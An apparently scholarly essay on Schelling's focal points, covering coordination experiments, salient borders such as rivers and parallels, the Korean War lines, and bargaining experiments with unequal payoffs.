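# Focal points and borders: why certain lines are chosen, why they last, and whether AI systems could settle on one that includes humans

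## Agreement without communication: coordination, salience and focal points

A focal point is a choice that people converge on without talking, because it stands out to all of them and each expects the others to see that it does. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He started with small puzzles about meeting places and numbers, then applied the idea to limited war and boundaries.

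Two parties look at the same map, and each must mark one line across it. They cannot communicate, and both gain only if they mark the same line. The map has ten usable lines, including a river and a ridge, and all ten are equally good for both sides. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each party does best by matching the other's choice and several matches are possible. Each of the ten matches is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its choice alone. If both have marked the river, for example, neither does better by switching to the ridge. Since all ten matches are equilibria, the concept of equilibrium alone gives the parties no way to choose among them.

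If both parties pick one of the ten lines at random, they match 10% of the time. Suppose instead that each picks the river with probability 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other nine lines, about 0.044 each. They both pick the river with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and they match on one of the other lines with probability 9 × 0.044², or about 0.018. They now match about 38% of the time, although the payoffs are the same. The increase comes from salience, the quality of standing out from the alternatives to a given set of people.

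A party that knows these odds should always mark the river rather than copy them, because the river matches the other side's choice 60% of the time and any other line matches it about 4% of the time. If both parties see this, they always match. The river would still be the best choice if each party had been inclined to mark it with probability 0.12 and every other line with probability a little under 0.10. So a slight difference in how noticeable the lines are can make agreement nearly certain once each side starts thinking about the other. The river is then the focal point, which from here on means the equilibrium that each party expects the others to expect, because it is salient to all of them.

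If the parties face the same map again a year later, the previous line is the obvious choice. A convention is a regularity that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, such as keeping to one side of the road. Either a focal point or an accident can start a convention.

Schelling cared most about tacit bargaining, in which parties deal with each other through actions and expectations, with little or no explicit negotiation. His examples include drivers jockeying in a traffic jam and neighbours who are not on speaking terms. People in these situations usually want different things but also want to avoid a clash. He began, though, with people who want exactly the same thing, because their only problem is to match each other's choices.

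### Schelling's informal questions

A man and his wife lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet. Guessing where she would like to go does not help him, because she will go where she thinks he will go, and he knows this. Each has to choose a place so obvious that both can be sure the other finds it obvious too.

Schelling put puzzles of this sort to acquaintances and readers of questionnaires, whom he called an "unscientific sample". In the one closest to a border problem, two parachutists land in the same area and must meet quickly to be rescued. Each has a map and knows the other has one, but neither knows where the other landed. The map shows roads, buildings, a pond and a single bridge. Seven of eight respondents chose the bridge as the meeting place.

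More people answered the other puzzles, about 40 for most of them. When people had to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. On a grid of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 people ticked the upper left corner, and all but three of the rest ticked another square on the diagonal from that corner. When people had to choose where in New York to meet a stranger who had the same instructions, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon as the meeting time. Of 41 people who had to split $100 into two piles in the same way as a partner, 36 made the piles equal.

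Schelling's voting puzzle shows that a very small difference between options can be enough for people to coordinate. In the first ballot, Robinson leads a field of five candidates with 29 votes, and Jones has 28. In the second, each voter wants only to end up with the majority. Twenty of 22 respondents voted for Robinson. When Schelling changed the puzzle so that the two candidates tied at 28, 16 of 18 respondents chose Jones, apparently because his name came earlier on the list. Schelling had expected the tie to show how hard it is to coordinate when nothing separates the leaders.

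Respondents coordinated less well on some puzzles. When they could write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1, so two random respondents would both have written it only about 16% of the time. When they could name any sum of money, 12 of 41 chose $1,000,000. Almost all the other answers were also powers of ten, so respondents largely agreed on the kind of answer to give, but their answers mostly didn't match.

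In Schelling's account, a good answer had to be both prominent and unique. He showed this by varying the parachutists' map. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads, and when it had many crossroads and one house, most went to the house. On one map of the second kind, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. A house may be the most eye-catching thing on a map, but if there are three houses, two people who each pick one have only a one in three chance of meeting. Prominence also depends on who is looking. Ordinary people lost on a circular plain might go to its centre, but only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

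These counts come from a few dozen people, many of them probably around New Haven, Connecticut, which may be why Grand Central did so well. The map result rests on eight people. Schelling also reported no comparison group of people who answered the same questions without a partner to match, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. If most people say "heads" whenever anyone mentions a coin, 36 out of 42 people choosing it is no evidence that anyone was reasoning about anyone else.

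### What comes to mind, and what people choose in order to match

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put a series of open questions to 178 people in two groups. One group could answer however they wished. The experimenters told members of the other group that each had an anonymous partner, drawn at random from the same room, and that the objective was to give the same answer as that partner. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces the instructions and several of the results.

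| Task | Free answers | Answers when trying to match | Chance that two people match, free and trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name any flower | rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6%, daisy 10.2%, tulip 9.1% | rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3%, daffodil 6.7% | 16%, 47% |
| Write any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 6.8%, 2000 6.8%, 1968 5.7% | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1%, 1969 5.6% | 2%, 39% |
| Write any colour | blue 38.6%, red 33.0%, green 12.5% | red 58.9%, blue 27.8% | 27%, 42% |
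| Write any positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2%, 10 5.7%, 1 4.5% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4%, 10 13.3%, 2 11.1% | 3%, 21% |

The last column is the sum of the squares of the listed shares, calculated as for the ten-line map. Including rarer answers would raise the figures a little. On every question people matched far better when they were trying to, so shared habits alone don't explain the convergence. On the coin question, 87% chose heads, almost exactly the proportion in Schelling's casual sample.

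Mehta and colleagues distinguished three meanings of "standing out". Primary salience is what comes to my mind, as when I mark the river because I noticed it. Secondary salience is what I expect to come to your mind, as when I mark the river because I think you will have noticed it. Schelling salience belongs to a selection rule that we both look for, one that would lead us to the same choice if we both followed it. "Mark the only river" is such a rule on a map with one river, and it works even if neither of us particularly likes rivers.

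The flower question fits secondary salience well. Roses are the commonest free answer, so somebody who wants to match should bet on roses, and two-thirds did. Numbers are harder to fit. Anyone who bet on the free answers would write 7, which was more than twice as common as 1, yet 40% of those trying to match wrote 1. The number 1 has a rule behind it, since it is the first positive number, while there are many ways to have a favourite. Colours changed places too, with red overtaking blue. The year question looks like a third reversal, but with around 90 people in each group the gap between 1971 and 1990 in the free answers comes to about one person. (My guess would be that 1971 was a common birth year in the room and 1990 the year of the session.)

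These reversals do not refute secondary salience, because the people trying to match had not seen the free answers. Someone who wrongly believes most people would write 1 when asked for a number will write 1 to match them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to ask a third group what they think others would say.

*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* reports that researchers have widely replicated and extended these early results since 1994, and that people easily identify focal points when every match pays everyone the same. One extension is relevant to maps, because a map allows any number of lines. In a 2017 experiment, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden found that people matched more often when they could give any answer than when they had to choose from a short list, although one would expect more options to make matching harder. Each rule that the subjects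 used to choose an answer would have produced more matching on the short lists if everyone had followed it. But people tended to use different rules in the two settings, and the rules they used for open questions worked better.

### Two explanations of how people match

The experiments raise a problem that Geurts takes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. The river's standing out doesn't in itself give me a reason to mark it. I have a reason only if I believe you will mark it, and you have a reason only if you believe I will, and so on without end. The two main explanations of focal points stop this regress in different places.

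In cognitive hierarchy theory, some people do not reason about others at all and simply take whatever appeals to them. Others reason one step and choose the best reply to those people. Still others reason two steps and reply to a mixture of the simpler types. This prevents the regress, because all the reasoning starts from unreflective choices and common beliefs about what those choices are. Geurts defends a similar view. He argues that Gilbert's standard of rationality is too strict, because real people reason only so far, and it is rational for each of them to allow for that in the others.

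In team reasoning, each party asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?" It looks for the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it, then carries out its own part.

The two theories predict the same choice on the original map but different choices on a modified one. Suppose that nine of the ten lines are similar rivers and the tenth is a drainage ditch. When people are free to mark any line they like, they mark a river and never the ditch. A party who reasons in steps therefore expects the other to mark a river, marks one too, and matches about 11% of the time. A team reasoner sees that two parties who both follow the rule "mark the ditch" will always match, while two who follow "mark a river" usually won't. If both parties reason this way, they choose the ditch, even though neither would have marked it in a free choice or guessed that the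 other would.

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested the two theories in Amsterdam and Nottingham. According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the human data, there were around 50 participants, and fourteen questions in each city, each with a fixed set of answers. Participants were given one of three instructions: simply choose an answer ("pick"), predict another participant's choice ("guess"), or try to match another participant's answer ("coordinate"). If people reason in steps, the most popular answers under "coordinate" should follow those under "guess", whereas team reasoning allows them to differ.

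The measure is the coordination index, the probability that two people drawn at random from a group have chosen the same option. If m of n people choose an option, it contributes m(m − 1) / n(n − 1), and the index is the sum of these contributions over all options. In Schelling's sixteen squares, the upper left corner alone, with 24 of 41 ticks, contributes 0.34, whereas random ticking would give an index of about 0.06. Multiplying the index by the number of options makes questions with different numbers of options comparable, since random choice then always scores 1. The river example at the start of this section scores about 3.8 on this scale.

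One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The Amsterdam answers illustrate the evidence for team reasoning. When Aharon and colleagues sorted them by type, people who were picking or guessing leaned towards extreme options, while people who had to coordinate shifted to a different kind of option and matched more often. The sorting was automated, so its categories are rough, but this shift is hard to explain if people trying to coordinate were only predicting what others would pick.

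A majority for the ditch would not settle the matter either. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) considers a more ordinary account, in which each person assumes the other chooses at random and responds as well as possible. On the modified map, I might see my options as "a river" and "the ditch", and assume you are equally likely to choose either. The ditch then gives me a one in two chance of a match, and any particular river one in eighteen, so I mark the ditch without considering what "we" should do. By the same reasoning, Schelling's parachutists would choose the only house on a map with many crossroads.

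This disagreement affects how to predict where a line will fall. If people reason in steps, it is enough to know which lines stand out, which one could learn by asking people individually. On either of the other accounts, one also has to know how the parties sort the lines into kinds, because they can settle on an inconspicuous line if it is the only one of a kind they both recognise.

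## Schelling's argument about rivers, parallels and battle lines

Armies facing each other across disputed ground want different things, but often both want to avoid a clash. Schelling thought this made their problem like that of the couple who lose each other in a store, and that armies therefore tend to stop at places both find obvious. He first made the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* and returned to it in *The Idiom of Military Action*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966) that draws heavily on the Korean War.

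### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that many different lines are better for both sides than fighting on. Suppose two armies contest a valley 100 km long, one from the west and one from the east. Each expects a war to leave it with half the valley on average, but with losses it considers as bad as losing 15 km of land. Each side's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if the two sides agree on no line, is therefore 35 km. Any line between 35 and 65 km from the valley's western end leaves both armies better off than a war would.

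The next premise is that an army will stop at a line only if it expects the other to stop there too. If the western army demands everything up to km 55, the eastern commander would rather accept than fight. But he also knows that the western commander would rather accept km 50, or even km 45, than fight. Both commanders know that an army could be pushed back from any line in the range. Schelling concluded that they must settle on a line from which neither side expects the other to retreat.

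Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses a game to show what happens when two rivals' expectations don't match. Each decides whether to claim a piece of land or defer. If one claims and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both claim, they clash and each gets −1, and if both defer, each gets 0. In two of the equilibria, one rival claims and the other defers. In a third, each claims with probability 0.9, so they clash 81% of the time. Each then averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, because the losses from clashes cancel the gains from the land. A line across the valley solves this game for every field at once, because both armies then know who claims what.

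The argument also depends on full negotiation being unavailable, too slow or not believed. *The Idiom of Military Action* concedes that, given enough time and enough lawyers, negotiators could have put a line across Korea almost anywhere and in any shape. Without such negotiation, each side has to show what it proposes through its forces' actions, which can only convey something simple. So the line has to be simple, recognizable and conspicuous. Each side must also be able to hold its own forces to the line, and a pilot can recognize a river more easily than a line drawn on his map.

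Salient lines should therefore be chosen more often than their practical worth explains. If a river crosses the valley at km 42, the western army would prefer km 50 but accept the river, because fighting is worth only 35 km to it and it can't count on the eastern army to stop anywhere else. The resulting line may be unfair. If the river were at km 30, the western army would rather fight.

Schelling tried this situation on his informal sample. Each person commanded one of two forces on a map and had to draw the line their troops would occupy. They wanted as much ground as possible without a clash, which would happen if the areas the two sides claimed overlapped or left a gap. Fourteen of the 22 people on one side and 14 of the 21 on the other drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 people drew 14 different lines, so only one of the 56 possible pairings of opposing commanders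 among them would have avoided a fight. Schelling thought people passed over the roads because there were several of them.

The puzzle's rules did not reward holding ground that was easy to defend, so the river's value as an obstacle did not affect anyone's result. Respondents may still have chosen the river partly because they had seen rivers used as borders on real maps.

### Why a small retreat signals a larger one

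In one of Schelling's examples, a negotiator who has been demanding 60% can come down to 50% and hold there. If he comes down to 49%, the other side assumes he will keep sliding. The extra 1% matters little in itself, but 49% is no different in kind from 48% or 47%, so he can't explain why he would stop there.

The same reasoning applies to battle lines. Suppose the western army is retreating, and the eastern commander thinks it is equally likely to be planning a stand or falling apart. An army planning a stand stops at the river, because the enemy will recognize a stand there. An army that is falling apart stops wherever the pursuit slackens, which is at the river one time in ten. If the western army stops at the river, the eastern commander should put the probability of a stand at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If it stops in open fields 2 km behind the river, he should conclude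 that it is falling apart and attack. The western commander can work this out too, so he has good reason to fight for the river even if the 2 km of land behind it are worthless.

The advancing army has a similar reason to stop. If it halts at the river, its enemy can believe that it wanted only the land up to the river. If it goes a little past the river, the enemy can't tell where the army will stop and may decide to fight for everything.

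This reasoning applies to more than land. According to *The Idiom of Military Action*, China could not easily have joined the Korean War with just two divisions, because nobody would have expected it to stop at two when a third could make a difference. When China did enter, it did so with a large force. The chapter also explains that a government that wants to frighten its opponent crosses a limit suddenly and openly, while one that only wants the tactical advantage tries to blur the limit, for example by attacking airfields on the far side and calling it "hot pursuit".

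### Korea, 1945 to 1953

The Korean War was Schelling's main example of a limited war. Accounts based on salience and on military power make different predictions about most of its lines.

| Line | Prediction from salience | Prediction from military power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38th parallel, 1945 | The Soviet and American armies both stop there | Soviet troops, who arrived first, take most or all of Korea | Soviet troops stopped at the parallel |
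| 38th parallel, 1950 | The winning side stops there | The winning side keeps going | North Korea crossed it going south, then American-led forces crossed it going north |
| Yalu River, from 1950 | Bombing stops at the river | Bombing reaches bases in China, unless fear of a wider war prevents it | The United States bombed up to the river but not across it |
| Armistice line, 1953 | The parallel, or perhaps the front | The front | The front |

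In August 1945, American officers proposed the 38th parallel as the boundary between the zones in Korea where each army would accept the Japanese surrender. Soviet troops were already there and could have gone much further south before the Americans landed in September, but they stopped at the parallel. This resembles one of Schelling's stories, in which two parachutists have to find each other after their plane fails. Just before it failed, one had idly remarked that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. The other hates climbing but goes there because nobody has suggested anywhere else. The American proposal was likewise the only one on offer. But Soviet leaders may have held back because they wanted American goodwill elsewhere, particularly over the occupation of Japan, so salience explains why the line was a parallel better than it explains why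 the stronger army in Korea stopped at all.

By 1950 the parallel had been the dividing line for five years, yet it stopped neither side. North Korea invaded across it in June. After the landing at Inchon in September, American-led United Nations forces had to decide whether to follow the retreating North Koreans across it. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* describes the North Koreans as no longer able to offer organized resistance. After some hesitation, the American government judged the risk of Chinese intervention negligible, partly because it saw none of the preparations China would have needed, such as moving large numbers of troops south of the Yalu.

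The valley example shows why the parallel could not hold under those conditions. If the western army now expects 80 km from a war, with losses still equivalent to 15 km, it will reject any border short of km 65, including the river at km 42. A side that expects to win nearly everything with few losses has no reason to stop at a focal line. This is consistent with Schelling's argument only because his first premise no longer held.

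The Chinese response is harder to interpret. In early October Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. That he named the parallel, and not a point some distance beyond it, looks like good evidence for salience. Yet *The Idiom of Military Action* attributes China's entry mainly to a tactical need to keep the Americans from conquering all of Korea, and finds no obvious incident that set it off. Elsewhere in *Arms and Influence* Schelling admitted he found it hard to explain why the Chinese came in so secretly. Had they entered early and openly, the American-led forces might have been content to stop around Pyongyang, close to the peninsula's narrow "waist". Schelling considered the waist the main alternative to the parallel as a stopping place, but the American-led forces went past it.

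The Yalu worked better as a limit, at least on bombing. It is both a river and a national border, which Schelling called "doubly distinctive." He imagined an enemy putting a pin in a map for every bomb that fell. The enemy would see the rule at once if all the pins were south of the Yalu, but would see only a puzzling scatter if they were all south of some irregular line marked only on American maps. Somebody would have had to propose such a line, whereas both sides only had to accept the Yalu. The Chinese seem to have observed a similar limit. The chapter cites the strategist Morton Halperin's finding that they were willing to bomb South Korea only from airfields in North Korea, which American-led air attacks kept mostly unusable.

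However, the Yalu example can't show that bombing stopped at the river because the river was conspicuous. Bombing north of it meant attacking China, a Soviet ally, and a government that feared a larger war would have stopped at the border even if the border had been hard to see. The river also didn't limit the movement of armies, since Chinese troops crossed it in great numbers.

Military power best explains the Korean armistice line. When talks opened in July 1951, the communist side proposed returning to the 38th parallel. The United Nations side first asked for a line well north of the front and later settled for the front itself. The 1953 armistice line runs south of the parallel in the west and north of it in the east, roughly where the armies stood. This line also fits Schelling's argument, because he counted "the battle line itself" among the conspicuous lines. But a return to the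 parallel would have fit at least as well, so the case is weak evidence for his argument.

Two details fit Schelling's argument better. The line that the United Nations side stopped demanding had no landmark along it. The front also settled near the parallel, although it could have settled in many other places on the peninsula. In mid-1951 American commanders halted their general advance on defensible ground, most of it a little north of the parallel. It's possible that the armies stopped in that area because of the parallel and chose their exact positions because of the hills. But exhaustion and long supply lines could have stopped them in much the same place.

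### A river as an obstacle and as a landmark

The Korean example doesn't rule out that armies stop at rivers because rivers are hard to cross. George Curzon, a former Viceroy of India, discussed rivers as both obstacles and landmarks in his 1907 lecture *Frontiers*. A river delays an enemy and lets the defender concentrate on a few bridges and fords. It also needs no survey, both sides usually know it well, and diplomats can easily write it into a treaty.

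A line that is easy to recognize may not be the best one to defend. Curzon thought the crest of a mountain range, or the divide between its river basins, was the best and fairest place to divide it, because anyone can identify it without instruments. But an army defending a range wants to hold both ends of the passes, so British outposts in India had moved beyond them to places such as Chaman. Similarly, Augustus chose the Rhine and the Danube as the frontiers of the Roman Empire, but the Romans soon crossed them for strategic reasons. Two opposing armies can recognize the same crest, but the best line for defence is different for each because both want to hold the far end of the passes.

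Deserts and parallels show even more clearly that being a good obstacle and being a good landmark are separate advantages. Curzon quotes Napoleon, who ranked deserts as the greatest obstacle on a frontier, mountains second and rivers third. A desert is therefore a better obstacle than a river, but it is a worse landmark because it is a wide area with no obvious line in it. A parallel is no obstacle at all, yet the United States and Britain chose the 49th parallel for much of the US-Canada border, so defence cannot be the only thing that decides where borders go.

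That border was also obvious to a diplomat with a map long before anyone standing in the forest could see it. Fifty years after the treaty, surveyors were still cutting a strip 100 yards wide through the trees and marking it with iron pillars and cairns. Schelling's argument requires the line to be conspicuous to the people who are supposed to stop at it.

Curzon's reading of history doesn't support Schelling. He held that rivers connect people more than they separate them, that the same people often live on both banks, and that when rivers had become frontiers, the reasons were almost always strategic. He also noted that rivers move. The Helmand, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, had needed two boundary commissions in thirty years. Curzon was an experienced administrator who had spent years worrying about the defence of India, and he gave no count of borders to support these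 judgements. Data are a better guide to how often rivers became borders and how much trouble they caused.

A defender of Schelling can accept that military strength limits the line in the valley to somewhere between km 35 and km 65, and that salience only picks a line from that range. But Schelling suspected that a focal point often gives bargaining power to the side it favours, and doesn't merely reflect the sides' existing strength. If he is right, two equally strong armies can end up with 42 km and 58 km because of where a river runs, whereas an account based on power alone would put the line near km 50.

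### When the parties can talk

Borders are usually negotiated, but parties who can talk may still need a feature of the landscape to settle on. The forum writer johnswentworth argues in *johnswentworth comments on Parable of the Dammed* that each party in a negotiation says whatever would help bring about the line it prefers. The other party knows this and discounts what it hears, so the talk carries no information about which line will hold. This is overstated, because parties can learn from each other's offers and can make commitments that would hurt them to break. But a general would say "we will never retreat past this village" whether or not he meant it.

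Another participant in the exchange replied that a river makes a good boundary in practice because everybody can see when somebody crosses it. Schelling agreed that this helps. But visibility can't explain the choice of a parallel through a forest, where a patrol could cross the line without knowing.

Schelling's evidence that focal points survive in open negotiation is mostly anecdotal. Negotiators split the difference, settle on round numbers or copy an earlier agreement that has no logical bearing on theirs. After considering many formulas for funding a United Nations relief agency in the 1940s, governments agreed on a flat 1% of gross national product. The United States had wanted that formula all along, so American power would also explain the result. Schelling also argued that bargaining skill matters most before the talks start, when the parties decide which facts and precedents are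 relevant. A committee told to divide "taxes" will think of different precedents from one told to divide "dues".

Schelling says in *The Idiom of Military Action* that negotiated truce lines are rarely as simple as unnegotiated ones. The Korean armistice line fits this pattern. It came out of two years of talks and follows no river or parallel. His argument therefore implies that the less two sides can negotiate, the more often their line should follow an obvious feature.

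### Salience assigned after the fact

The participant who raised the practical point about rivers also complained that there is no rigid theory of focal points, and that a focal point "can be anything that is salient". Schelling lists analogy, precedent, accidental arrangement, symmetry, geometry and who the parties are among the things that can make a solution stand out. In Korea alone he pointed to the parallel, the waist, the Yalu, the coast and the battle line. With so many candidates, a historian could find a focal point near almost any line the armies might have agreed on.

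Schelling answered a related charge, that the whole idea is mystical, by pointing to his questionnaires. If people who can't communicate draw the same line on a map, then they can detect its salience, and nobody has invented it after seeing a treaty. This is a good answer, but it shows only that people can coordinate on a river, not that any actual border came about this way.

A better answer would be to make the prediction first. Schelling remarked that a cynic could often have predicted the outcome of a negotiation from some "obvious" focus, without much regard to the merits of the case or the pressure each side applied. A researcher could test this by giving people maps of a region from before a settlement and asking them to try to draw the same line as a partner. The respondents must not know the outcome, but they should know roughly what the original parties knew, because an old provincial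 boundary that was obvious to two governments may mean nothing to a student in another country. This second condition is hard to meet for any war that ended decades ago.

Several results would count against Schelling's account of borders:

- The lines that respondents converge on become borders no more often than other lines that are equally easy to defend.
- Retreating armies halt in open country just behind a landmark as often as they halt at the next landmark.
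- Truce lines that emerge without talks are as irregular as negotiated ones.
- Evenly matched parties ignore an off-centre river and divide the land equally.

The comparison with other defensible lines needs data on real borders. Such data can also be used to study old administrative boundaries, which are easy to recognize but often hard to defend. The case of an off-centre river is easier to study, because an experimenter can reproduce it in a laboratory by giving two people a salient option that pays one of them more than the other.

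## When the two sides prefer different lines

In most of Schelling's puzzles, people didn't care which answer they gave as long as it matched their partner's. Governments dividing land do care where the line goes, because moving it gives one of them more land and the other less.

Suppose A and B must each mark one of two lines on a map without communicating. If both mark the river, A's share is worth 60 and B's is worth 40. If both mark the ridge, A gets 40 and B gets 60. If they mark different lines, they clash and both get 0. A prefers the river and B prefers the ridge, but both matches are equilibria because a side that switched alone would get 0. Game theorists call this a "battle of the sexes", after a story about a couple who want to go out together but disagree about where.

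In another equilibrium, both sides choose at random. A marks the river with probability 0.6, and B marks the ridge with probability 0.6. B then expects 0.6 × 40 = 24 from the river and 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the ridge, so B can't gain by favouring either, and the same holds for A. They match on each line with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so they match 48% of the time in total, and each side expects 24.

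If the river is focal, B gets 40 by accepting it. That is less than the 60 B wanted but much more than 24, so B has a selfish reason to accept the line that favours A.

If B thinks A will mark the river with probability q, marking the river is worth 40q to B on average and marking the ridge is worth 60(1 − q), so B should mark the river only if q is above 0.6. When the lines were equally good for both sides, anything above 0.5 was enough. In general, if a side's preferred line is worth L to it and the other line is worth S, it should mark the worse line only if it is more than L / (L + S) sure that the other side will too. That threshold is 55% for payoffs of 6 and 5, and 91% for payoffs of 10 and 1. A slight difference in how noticeable the lines are can therefore settle the game when the payoffs are close, but not when they are far apart.

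### A focal line has to be an equilibrium

Now suppose A's disagreement payoff rises to 50, perhaps because A's army could hold half the land anyway, while B's stays at 0. If B marks the ridge, A gets 40 by marking it too and 50 by refusing. If B marks the river, A gets 60 by matching and 50 by refusing. A does better with the river whatever B does, so the only remaining equilibrium is for both to mark it. A would turn down the ridge however famous it was. If B's disagreement payoff also rose, to 45, B would refuse the river, and neither line could hold.

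As a general rule, salience selects among equilibria but does not create them. Crawford's lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* (2013) show that there are usually many to choose from. In his example, two people each write down how much of something they want. If their demands are compatible, they get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get their disagreement payoffs. Any pair of demands that adds up to the whole amount is an equilibrium, provided neither person would rather disagree, because asking for less would only reduce a person's share and asking for more would cause a disagreement.

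This is why a river in the previous section's valley could be focal at km 42 but not at km 30.

A river can also change the payoffs, for example by making the land behind it easier to defend. That might make an unacceptable line acceptable, but only because the river is an obstacle. An equally good obstacle that nobody had heard of would have the same effect.

### Ten cents

The river-and-ridge game shows that B should accept a focal river. Experiments test whether people in B's position do.

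Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student. Each had to go to either the Sears Tower, then the city's tallest building, or the AT&T Building across the street. When a match at either building paid both players $100, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two of them drawn at random would match 82% of the time. The experimenters then raised one payoff at each building to $101, so each player did slightly better at a different building. Only 60% of 99 people now chose the Sears Tower, so pairs would match only a little more than half the time.

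The money was hypothetical for these respondents. In a second game, students were paired with an anonymous classmate and chose X or Y for real payments. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* gives the results below. The last column is the match rate in the random equilibrium, calculated the same way as for the river and the ridge.

| Payoffs when the players match | Chose X | Chance that two players match | Match rate in the random equilibrium |
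|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% | 50% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% | 44% |

When the two payoffs differed by only ten cents, the students matched less often than they would have by tossing coins. When the larger payoff was $5.10, they tended to choose the option that paid their partner more, but when it was $6 or $10, most of them chose the option that paid themselves more. Either way, the two players in a pair tended to choose different options.

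Crawford and colleagues suggest that the players reasoned in a few steps, as in the cognitive hierarchy theory described earlier. Suppose each player thinks the other will choose their own larger payoff with probability 0.54. Conceding is then worth 0.54 × $5 = $2.70. When the larger payoff is $5.10, insisting is worth 0.46 × $5.10 = $2.35, so both players concede and fail to coordinate. When it is $6, insisting is worth $2.76, so both insist and again fail to coordinate. The letter X plays no part in this reasoning, and many players seem to have stopped using the label once the payoffs differed.

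Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, repeated the X and Y games with every payoff divided by ten in one version and tripled in another. Larger stakes made people choose the salient label more often when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal. With unequal payoffs, people matched about as often as in the random equilibrium. In the river-and-ridge game, tripling every payoff leaves B needing the same 60% confidence as before, which may explain why larger stakes didn't help when the payoffs were unequal.

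### Discs on a table

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) reports a result more favourable to Schelling, from a game that looks more like dividing land. Two players see a table of 9 × 9 squares, with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Discs with cash values lie on the table, and each player privately claims some. If no disc is claimed by both players, each keeps what they claimed. Otherwise both get nothing.

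The simplest games had two discs of different value. In one version, each disc lay near a different base, so "take the one closer to you" was an obvious rule. In the other, each disc was equally far from both bases. The payoffs were the same in both versions.

| Values of the two discs | Share of the money players earned, discs near bases | Share earned, discs in neutral positions | Share in the random equilibrium |
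|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% | 50% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 50% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 40% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 17% |

Closeness still helped significantly with discs worth 6 and 5, where about 77% of players claimed the nearer disc, and with discs worth 8 and 3, where about 64% did. With discs worth 10 and 1 it made almost no difference. The theory in the first part of this section predicts this order, since the player near the less valuable disc needs to be 55% sure in the first case, 73% in the second and 91% in the third.

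Players in the neutral 10 and 1 game did about twice as well as the random equilibrium predicts, so more of them must have settled for the disc worth 1 than the theory predicts. People bargaining over very unequal shares may be less stubborn than the theory assumes, even when there is no cue on the table about who should give way.

Isoni and colleagues also used tables with four and eight discs. The number of possible claims grows very quickly with the number of discs, which ought to make agreement harder. But players could still find an obvious division by closeness or by treating a cluster of discs as a single unit, and they agreed considerably more often on tables with these cues than on neutral ones. They could also claim less by leaving alone the discs near the middle column, much as opposing armies can leave a strip of land empty between them.

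### Why closeness did better than X

Closeness may have been a stronger cue, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. With equal payoffs, closeness got players 84% of the money, while the label X produced a match 64% of the time. But the Sears Tower was about as strong a cue as closeness when the payoffs were equal, and it lost most of its effect when they differed by a single dollar. This comparison is rough because the money in the Sears Tower game was imaginary.

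The way the experimenters presented the choice probably mattered more. In the instructions that Crawford and colleagues published, a player circles "I choose X", followed by what each player would get. Those players were therefore comparing two unequal splits, while players at the bargaining table were claiming objects. Closeness also links each disc to a particular player, whereas the letter X is no more connected with one player than with the other. People may even feel that the nearer disc is theirs, in which case the effect comes partly from ideas about ownership and not only from salience.

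An older experiment supports the idea that players agree on an outcome more often when it is connected with one of them. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes a 1993 study by Cooper and colleagues in which matching choices paid one player 600 points and the other 200. In the plain game, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome only 19% of the time. The experimenters then gave the first player the option of not playing, which paid each player 100 points. Nobody should want this option, since any match pays each player at least 200, but pairs now reached the first player's preferred outcome 63% of the time. The figure was 62% when the first player chose earlier, even though the second player did not learn that choice before making their own. It was 96% when the first player could send a nonbinding message. Each change drew attention to the first player, and both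 players seem to have taken this as a sign of who should get the larger share. The American proposal to divide Korea at the 38th parallel may have had a similar advantage because it was the only proposal on offer.

In a border dispute, one side may get less than the other, and one side may have to give up the line it prefers. The bargaining table also lets experimenters separate these two problems. In *The pizza night game*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) did so with a game in which the same player gets the larger payoff wherever the two meet. In their story, a couple must choose between two pizza restaurants, and the wife likes pizza more than her husband does. He will enjoy the evening less than she will at either restaurant, but he has no reason to prefer one over the other. Pairs agreed more often in this game than in the battle of the sexes, even when one player got 17 and the other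 got 4. The main obstacle was conflict over which match to choose, and inequality mattered less.

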